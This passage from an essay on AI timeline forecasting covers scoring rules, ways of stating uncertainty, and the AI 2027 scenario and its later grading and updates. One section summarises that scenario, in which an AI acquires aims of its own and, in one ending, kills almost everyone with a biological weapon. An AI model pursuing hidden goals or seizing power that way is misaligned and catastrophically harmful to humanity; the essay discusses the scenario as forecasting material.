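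Squaring the error gives people a reason to be honest, because they minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 50% to sound bold, or 10% to sound sober, her expected penalty rises to 0.25.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Averages over many questions are more informative, but only if the questions are reasonably independent. The AI questions of the last 18 months were not, because the results for FrontierMath, programming tests, the METR horizon and revenue all depended on how fast AI models were improving. Someone who misjudged that pace would have been wrong on nearly every question, so six misses in the same direction may be little more evidence of poor forecasting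 than one.

The recent record also fails to settle forecasts for 2040 or 2060 for other reasons. Many people with long timelines expect quick progress on tests and slow change outside the laboratory, and so far both expectations have held. A trend that has held since 2024 may slow for lack of chips, power or ideas, or it may speed up again. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about the risks of AI after debating them for months, which suggests that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to questions about unprecedented events.

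Still, the misses should change people's forecasts. Anyone who chose 2050 because they expected AI to fail at original mathematics until the 2040s no longer has that reason, and should either name another obstacle or choose an earlier date. LEAP's panellists have raised their expectations somewhat. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked them to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. But the panel's median date for AGI, 2050, also comes from spring 2026, before the mathematical results of September, so a careful writer would give the month of the forecast along with the date.

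### Checking a quoted forecast

Suppose that a headline reads "Experts expect human-level AI by 2050". These checks take perhaps half an hour:

1. Find the original question and copy out the milestone word for word. "All tasks", "all occupations" and "AGI" have produced dates many decades apart.
2. Decide whether the milestone is an ability in a laboratory, widespread use, or a change in the economy.
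3. Look for the date on which people answered, which may be almost two years before publication.
4. See who answered, how many declined, and whether they gain from being believed.
5. Work out what kind of number it is. It could be a probability, a share of people, or a median that applies only if the event happens at all. For a conditional median, multiply by the chance of the condition.
6. Get at least two more points from the forecast, such as the years for a 25% and a 75% chance, and find out how widely the respondents disagreed.
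7. Check whether the same people gave a different answer to another wording, and whether the publisher has since corrected the figure.
8. Look up how the same forecasters did on questions that have already been settled, and whether those questions resemble this one.

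## Stating a timeline in numbers, words and charts without losing trust

Anyone who has checked a forecast still has to state it, and a sentence short enough for people to repeat will leave out part of it, sometimes a large part.

### One forecast and four true sentences about it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher with a reputation for early dates, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. He publishes his whole distribution, and Ord's Forethought essay reproduced the version current in March 2026. The milestone was an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the forecast by US presidential term:

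| Period | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Present term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | 100% |

A journalist could take four true sentences from this forecast:

- "The most likely year is 2028." Readers would not learn that Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance of its happening by then.
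- "There are even odds by 2030." Readers would not learn how long the wait might be if AI missed that date.
- "It could come as soon as 2027." He put the chance of that at roughly 10%.
- "It could take until after 2050." He put the chance of that at roughly 10% too.

The last two sentences have equal support, but someone who read only one would not guess the other. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the news site Defense One, used the first kind of wording in November. According to its headline, experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Such a phrase gives the early end of a forecast, and readers have to guess the middle.

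### The forecast has moved since March

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from 2022 until January 2025 and moved to 2028 that February, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his research group's record of its own statements. By March 2026 the median was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected. In August a reader of the AI Futures Project blog quoted Kokotajlo's new median as November 2028.

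The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) put the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a contribution from AI by November. This surprise suggests that a carefully stated range can be too narrow, though it does not by itself discredit the model.

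Other people who follow the subject closely did not go as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people had begun to expect superintelligence that year. He also listed six things people may mean by a "timeline", ranging from the time until a system has a certain ability to the time until everyone is dead.

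The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In its August update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about this. It had implied in its supplementary notes that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown, but the forecasters had not thought much about one, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. This assumption can change the number. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by some date if nobody intervenes, but also sees a 20% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the chance of arrival by that date to 10%. Her overall forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Reporting 50% without the condition would overstate the chance she gives to arrival by that date.

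### Whether to name a year at all

Ord argues against summing up an AI timeline in a single year. In March, Kokotajlo's median was four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five. Ord says most people read a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will read it as a median. If the year passes uneventfully, the public may dismiss whoever named it and everyone with similar views. Ord expected some of this to happen in 2027, because many news outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction.

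Ord imagines explaining the whole distribution to a smart policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, because it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord concedes that "no idea" undersells the forecast, but he much prefers this summary to "four years".

It undersells the forecast rather badly. Kokotajlo put a 63% chance on arrival before January 2033, a strong claim that a government would want to hear. The one-in-five chance of a date outside the range also needs explaining, because half of it lies before the range begins, and a listener could easily take all of it to mean "later". And some officials who hear that nobody knows will feel free to choose the date that suits them. Ord himself warns about this, comparing such an official to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has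 a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

People can check a forecast that names a year. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when any particular one is unlikely. Someone who says only that AI will match experts "between next year and the 2050s" can go decades without being wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but put the chance of it coming true at around 6%. It recommended that the company be more precise, with a milestone that people could test and some earlier predictions to check along the way.

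Both sides have reasonable concerns, and attaching a probability to a date meets most of them. "A 28% chance before January 2029" gives people a date they can remember and a probability they can score. If January 2029 arrives and the event hasn't happened, nobody can fairly say that the forecaster promised it would.

### Dates, ranges and charts

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of research from many fields, arranged the ways of expressing uncertainty on a nine-step scale. At the top is a full probability distribution and at the bottom is a flat denial that there is any doubt. Most statements about AI timelines use one of six formats from somewhere on that scale. Here they are with Kokotajlo's March forecast:

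| Format | Example | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "AGI in 2030" | A deadline |
| Range | "Between 2027 and the 2050s" | The best guess is in the middle |
| Probability by a date | "A 28% chance before January 2029" | It won't happen |
| Chart | A curve that peaks in 2028 | It will happen at the peak |
| Words | "It could well come within a few years" | Whatever probability the reader has in mind |
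| Words with numbers | "Unlikely (28%) before January 2029, likely (76%) before January 2037" | Few, unless an editor cuts the numbers |

Readers who see only a range have to guess which values in it are most likely. In an early experiment described in the review, Johnson and Slovic told people that a chemical in drinking water most likely carried a cancer risk of 1 in a million, but that the risk could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest figure was correct. Dieckmann and colleagues found that most people who saw only a range assumed either that every value in it was equally likely or that values near the middle were more likely. Readers who made either assumption about Kokotajlo's range would place his best guess in the late 2030s, several years after his actual median.

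Giving a best estimate inside the range helps, because more people then picture the values as clustering around it. But it does not show that Kokotajlo's distribution is lopsided, with a steep rise and a long tail, so a writer has to say so. Prior beliefs also affect how people read a range. When Dieckmann and colleagues showed people a range for future global warming, those who accepted climate change tended to think the higher values were more likely, and those who doubted it tended to favour the lower ones. Explaining how to read the range reduced the effect. Enthusiasts and sceptics may well do the same with a range of dates for AI.

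A chart can show the lopsidedness directly, though researchers have little evidence about which charts people understand best. Readers of bar charts treat values inside the bar as more likely than values just beyond its end, even when the chart marks the margin of error. A bar running from today to 2030 would therefore be a poor way to show a median of 2030. A curve showing the probability of each year avoids this problem but draws attention to its peak. Kokotajlo's forecast peaked in 2028, but he thought it 73% likely that the milestone would come later. A line showing the running total of the probabilities has no such peak, and readers can use it to find the chance that the milestone will arrive by any year. The table of presidential terms gives much the same information to people who dislike graphs.

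### What "likely" means to different people

Words alone can convey probability badly, as Sherman Kent, one of the founders of intelligence analysis at the CIA, found. His 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes a 1951 official estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

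Kent proposed fixing the meaning of a few phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, later adopted a scale of its own. Such scales are known as calibrated language:

| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | IPCC's phrase | IPCC's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
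| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The IPCC also has terms for the extremes, such as "virtually certain" for 99% and above. Its categories overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who sees only "likely" cannot tell whether the chance is 70% or 95%.

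A published scale works only if readers use it, and many do not. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the IPCC*, asked people what probabilities the IPCC meant in sentences from its 2007 report. People's answers were too close to 50%. They read "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" as more likely. Even people who could consult the IPCC's table did this. When the researchers put the numerical range beside the words in each sentence, the answers moved closer to the official meaning.

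*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson, 2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and putting the numbers beside the words again helped. How people interpreted the words also depended on their views about climate change. A writer who uses "likely" about AI should put the percentage next to it every time, because few readers will turn to a glossary.

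Calibrated words have another weakness when the stakes are high. On the IPCC's scale, Kokotajlo's 28% chance before January 2029 is "unlikely", which is accurate, but many readers will stop there. Few people would call a 28% chance of a house fire "unlikely" and say no more. Neither scale has a word for something that probably won't happen soon but already deserves preparation, so the forecast has to include the number.

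The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which reflects how much evidence there is and how much experts agree. In their review, van der Bles and colleagues similarly distinguish direct uncertainty, which is doubt about the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind it. As an example of an institution blurring the two, they cite the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence of a link is equally strong for both. Many people took this to mean that the two are equally dangerous.

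An AI timeline needs to state both a probability and how much confidence the forecaster has in it. Two forecasters could each give a 50% chance by 2035, one after years of work on the question and the other because 50% seemed a safe answer. Readers need to know which forecast is based on more evidence. "High confidence in a low probability" is a sensible statement, but it will confuse readers if it isn't explained.

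### What admitting doubt does to trust

Many scientists and officials fear that the public will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best direct test of this, five British experiments carried out online and on the BBC News website with 5,780 people in all.

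In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the main figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the number and the people behind it. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the main figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The drop for the range was too small to distinguish from chance.

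The researchers later pooled the results of their four online experiments. The table shows how far each group differed from the group that saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations, a unit in which 0.2 usually counts as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one:

| Rating | Range in numbers, with the main figure | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
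| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People noticed the uncertainty. A range made them trust the number slightly less, but they trusted the source about as much as before. The verbal statement reduced trust considerably more, perhaps partly because it was vaguer. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost any amount, and people who read it thought the figure was much less certain than those who saw the range did.

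The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty, and its results bear on Ord's advice. Giving a central figure with a range did not measurably reduce trust in the number, but giving only a range did. Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not reduce trust either, but that was because readers did not notice any uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues therefore recommend giving a central figure with a range. If the same holds for AI, a forecaster who drops the median because it misleads people, and gives only a range, may lose some trust that she could have kept by giving both.

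The fourth experiment used migration figures, which are much more contentious, and a sample representative of the UK by age, gender and region. People hostile to immigration trusted the numbers less whichever version they read, but mentioning uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

The last experiment took place on the live BBC News site on 15 October 2019. Readers of a story about the labour market saw unemployment given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Of the 1,531 people who answered the survey, those who had seen the range thought the figure a little less certain than the others did, but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. The respondents were volunteers who already thought well of official statisticians, so this was a fairly easy test.

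No format in any of the experiments increased trust, so they don't support recommending candour as a way to win over an audience. The results support the weaker claim that stating the uncertainty in official statistics numerically reduces trust very little.

### How far this applies to AI

The five experiments were about present facts, such as how many people are out of work. The researchers point out that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to handle. An unemployment figure also comes from a statistical office with a known method and a decades-long record, while an AI timeline usually comes from one person's judgement or from a company with something to sell.

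A wide range need not lose a forecaster much trust. In the third experiment, people were told that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and they lost little trust even though the top of the range was almost 13 times the bottom. Kokotajlo's March interval was wider still, running from about one year to about 25. People may also find a statistical office's margin of error more reassuring than one man's guess about the 2050s.

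The kind of uncertainty also matters. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted earlier experiments by the kind of uncertainty people had read about. The effects were mostly neutral or positive when people read about a margin of error or a probability, but tended to be negative when they read about experts disagreeing.

AI timelines involve both individual uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. Kokotajlo's distribution describes one person's doubts, but the gap between his median and Erdil's is a disagreement. It would be dishonest to protect trust by presenting the two views as one agreed margin of error. It is better to report the disagreement with numbers and explain it. For example, one forecaster expects AI to speed up AI research, and the other expects shortages of something else to hold it back.

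Kokotajlo's own group has this problem with every update, because its members publish separate forecasts. After the August update, one commenter on the AI Futures Project blog found this very odd and doubted that he would change his mind if the forecasters could not convince each other. Another replied that it was interesting in itself when people with similar information reached different dates. A third reader, commenting on a copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on another site, suggested that a group speaking to the public as one probably needed a simpler, unified message, but that its forecasters should otherwise feel no pressure to conform. The November update gave a range of 35–65%, a workable compromise that is short and does not hide the disagreement.

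None of these experiments used an AI timeline, but it would be simple and useful to run one that did. Researchers could show each group the same forecast in a different format: a date, a range, a median with a range, or a table of presidential terms. They could then ask people how much they trusted the forecaster and in what year they would decide that he had been wrong. The second question matters more for AI than for unemployment, because much of the worry is about what happens when a predicted date passes.

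### What a missed date costs

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, other things being equal, tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people where more of the earlier warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This is a correlation, but the most likely explanation is that people had learned to ignore the warnings.

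Forecasters can't preserve trust just by warning less. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed people in tornado-prone parts of the United States and found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lower trust. AI forecasters have missed plenty of events in the last 18 months. As Todd found, most expected slower progress than occurred. Always naming a late date to protect one's reputation can therefore damage trust too.

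In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, giving some groups more false alarms than others. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. When the advice included the probability of freezing, people followed it more often and made better decisions. People who are told there is a 70% chance of ice know to expect some nights without any.

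This is encouraging for anyone who has to talk about AI dates, but transformative AI would arrive only once. Road crews find out every morning whether the forecast was right, and over many nights they can learn that a 70% forecast fails about three times in ten. The public can still build up a record from smaller predictions, such as dates for AI agents or automated programming, and will probably judge the big forecast by how those turned out. That is another reason to give probabilities for the smaller predictions.

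### Whether to round towards the safer mistake

Suppose a speaker believes there is a 30% chance of AGI within ten years. Some people who worry about AI argue that she should simply say "AGI is near". They expect the public to drop words like "probably" and "a substantial chance" anyway, so her audience will end up believing either that AGI is near or that it isn't, and they think "near" is the less dangerous mistake.

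An invented example shows why this appeals to them. Suppose preparing for AGI that does not come causes a loss of 10 units, and being unprepared when it does come causes a loss of 100. If the chance of AGI is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7 when everyone hears "near" and 0.3 × 100 = 30 when everyone hears "not near". With these losses, it is better for the public to hear "near" whenever the true chance is above about 9%.

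The calculation assumes that every listener faces the same decision, but a government considering emergency plans faces a different one from a student considering whether to leave university. For the student, wrongly believing that AGI is near may be the more dangerous mistake. The calculation also ignores that the speaker will want people to believe her again next year. Finally, it assumes that nobody in the audience understands probability. Opponents of rounding reply that those who do are often the people who most need convincing, and that they will notice she claims to know more than anyone can.

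In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence assessments behind it had warned that the evidence was limited. The Butler Review, an official inquiry, later found no deliberate distortion, but it called the dossier's failure to make those warnings clear enough a "serious weakness". Van der Bles and colleagues wrote in a 2019 review that people, at least in the UK, saw the missing doubts as a key step towards war. The people who wrote the dossier may well have thought that overstating the threat was safer than understating it.

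It is better to state the probability one believes, in words that are hard to distort when repeated carelessly. Someone repeating "AGI will probably not arrive by 2030, but it might" can easily drop the second half. "There is a three-in-ten chance of AGI by 2030" is harder to distort, because the sentence makes no sense without the number. Some editors will still shorten it to "AGI by 2030", so a speaker can reasonably ask to see the headline.

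Rounding is reasonable when the belief itself is imprecise. After the August update, a reader asked why Kokotajlo had lowered his chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. Another reader answered that the change meant nothing because nobody knows the distribution for an unprecedented event. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his numbers, withdrew the statement and remarked that his views weren't very stable. "About a quarter" describes such a belief better than 23% does. Some critics go further, saying that a forecaster who can find no reason to prefer 40% to 50% should report both. Exact figures are still useful in a published model, where other people want to check the arithmetic.

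### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

Suppose a writer has used the phrase "AGI by 2030" in a draft article and has traced it to Kokotajlo's March forecast. She can fix the claim in five steps.

1. **Name the source and the date of the forecast.** "In March 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AGI by 2030." Readers can now look it up and ask whether he has changed his mind.
2. **Replace "AGI" with the milestone.** "In March 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo forecast that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030."
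3. **Say what kind of number 2030 is.** It was his median, so "forecast that AI would be" becomes "saw even odds of AI being".
4. **Add both ends of the range.** He gave about a 10% chance of its happening within a year and about a 10% chance of its taking more than 25 years.
5. **Give the main reason for doubt.** His group relied heavily on the growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. That growth may change pace, and it may be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

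The finished sentence is long, but a reader can follow it:

> In March 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. He gave about a 10% chance that this would happen within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. The range is wide because nobody knows whether AI's recent progress in programming will continue or carry over to other work.

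If only a headline will fit, "Forecaster sees even odds of expert-level AI by 2030, but it could take until the 2050s" keeps the most important parts of the forecast.

An article published in December 2026 would also need the newer forecast, and the same steps work for it:

In November 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35% to 65% if nobody deliberately slows its development. They relied most on an estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

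## Using a scenario without having it read as a prediction

Even a well-written forecast leaves out how AI would go from programming to doing everything else, who might try to stop it, and what the rest of us would notice along the way. Forecasters describe these things in scenarios, which are detailed accounts of one way the future could go. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Many people took it as a prediction about 2027, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors have been explaining what they meant ever since.

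### What a story adds to a number

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, its software research goes 50% faster with AI than it would with humans alone. In early 2027, AI is close to doing all of the company's programming, and China steals the system. Each generation of AI then helps to build the next, until AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. An employee leaks signs that the AI has aims of its own, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and humanity narrowly survives.

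Readers of the story can dispute individual steps, while someone who hears "a 30% chance by 2029" can do little more than agree or disagree. For example, a reader can accept that AI will automate programming and still deny that it will then master everything else. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to give people this kind of starting point, and that a story feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument.

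Writing the scenario also showed its authors a difficulty they might have missed if they had only been choosing a probability. They tried for a while to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find a version of world politics that allowed that much time and seemed realistic.

A detailed scenario also contains claims that people can check. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT was released, it anticipated sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. People can also act out a scenario. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027* and compared the work to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even if no war unfolds the way they do.

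### Why detail misleads

Details make a story more convincing but less likely to come true in full. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. About 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

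Professional forecasters have also judged a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The average answers were 0.14% and 0.47%. The longer story seemed more than three times as likely because the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break. Some critics of the Linda experiment think respondents took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That can't explain the Istanbul result, because each analyst saw only one version.

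Suppose an AI scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, so it is twice as likely to fail as to come true, even though each step is likely. Real scenarios also contain much less likely steps. *AI 2027* had to give its AI specific goals, and Lifland recalled on AXRP that he and his co-authors thought those goals were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Adding such a step to the five would cut the scenario's chance to between 3% and 7%.

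A story written one period at a time, as *AI 2027* was, can also place events too early, even if the writer chooses the most likely outcome at each step. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking ten. If the writer always chooses four months, the project in the story takes 20 months. But the chance that all five stages take four months is only 8% (0.6^5). The most likely result, with a 35% chance, is that two stages take ten months and the whole project takes 32, a year longer than in the story.

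A writer who always chooses the likelier option will also leave out surprises. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it will never appear in the scenario, though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, but he also knew that critics would seize on any particular one as absurd.

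### The year in the title

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defined this as AI that does programming tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman AI researcher follows in August, according to the project's *Takeoff Forecast*. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median for its arrival was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

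The year was partly left over from an earlier draft. It was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in January 2024. He changed his mind two months before publication, and Lifland says moving the events by a year would have taken a lot of work.

Readers had some reason to treat *AI 2027* as a forecast. On the website, the team described the story as their "best guess" and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," but also pointed out that it was only one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo wrote in the launch post that the team was "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". But the team did not add a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 was their modal year, and that their medians were later, until 22 November 2025, almost eight months after publication.

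The team counted almost a million visitors to the story's website in the first few weeks, and a video about it drew millions of views. Lifland said the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The title led more people to focus on the date than he had expected. He was glad that many had learned that AGI could come quickly, but disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the team had offered thousands of dollars in prizes.

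### An old mode and a new median

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later, to the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved to January 2035. Around then *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and *Inc* wrote that the expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027". Humanity ends in only one of the scenario's two endings, and that happens in 2030.

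In reply, AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new medians. The figures for Kokotajlo, with the newer mode as Lifland later gave it on AXRP, show how much this matters:

| Kokotajlo's AGI forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Median | 2028 | December 2030 |

If each year given without a more specific date means the middle of that year, his median moved by about two and a half years and his mode by one or two. Subtracting the old mode from the new median gives about three and a half years.

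Some newspapers also wrongly attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo. The site showed the results of the project's new model with Lifland's settings, and labelled them that way. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was about four years earlier than Lifland's.

The newspapers correctly reported that the forecast had moved later, but they misstated how far and wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently published its old medians or its new mode. It then changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings. The authors also wrote to each publication's general contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

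### Grading the story

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened so far. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 meant that events were on schedule and 0.5 meant that they were moving half as fast. They estimated that events overall were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

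The story's accuracy varied a lot from item to item. In the story, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the story's $18 billion. A $500 billion valuation, which the story placed in June 2025, came in October.

To turn a pace into a date, divide the time the story allows by the pace. In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication:

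| Pace | Start of the rapid advance | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 21 months: January 2027 | 33 months: December 2027 |
| 65% | 32 months: December 2027 | 51 months: mid-2029 |
| 75% | 28 months: August 2027 | 44 months: December 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put the 65% version slightly later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

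They got the 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. They also found an error in a graph they had published with *AI 2027*. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was slightly ahead of the curve they had meant to draw, but only about two-thirds as fast as the one they had drawn.

A critic pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's contribution to speeding up research was only 17% of what the story predicted for that point. This is a serious objection because the rest of the plot depends on that speedup, and good results for data-centre construction do not make up for the shortfall.

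Outside readers can grade a scenario too. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events due by August had essentially happened by the end of September, and called the early predictions "substantially vindicated". The events took six months rather than the five in the scenario, a pace of 83%, and these were the easiest predictions to verify.

### The forecasts move earlier again

In its April update, AI Futures Project used a lower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team titled it "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" and used a subtitle to remind readers that they had promised to update in both directions.

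Kokotajlo's reasons were partly measurement and partly judgement. He now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI would have to manage before it could replace programmers, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of 16 August gave the chance of an Automated Coder as three dates for each forecaster, assuming that AI companies go as fast as they can:

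| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors wrote that their timelines had become slightly shorter and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

The August update included a calculation that readers could redo with their own numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. A sceptic who thinks that AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast would start from a gain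 of 0.2. At the same growth rate, reaching 19 would take about 33 months, until May 2029. The two can then argue about the current speed-up, which can be measured, instead of whether 2028 sounds plausible.

### November's title and November's text

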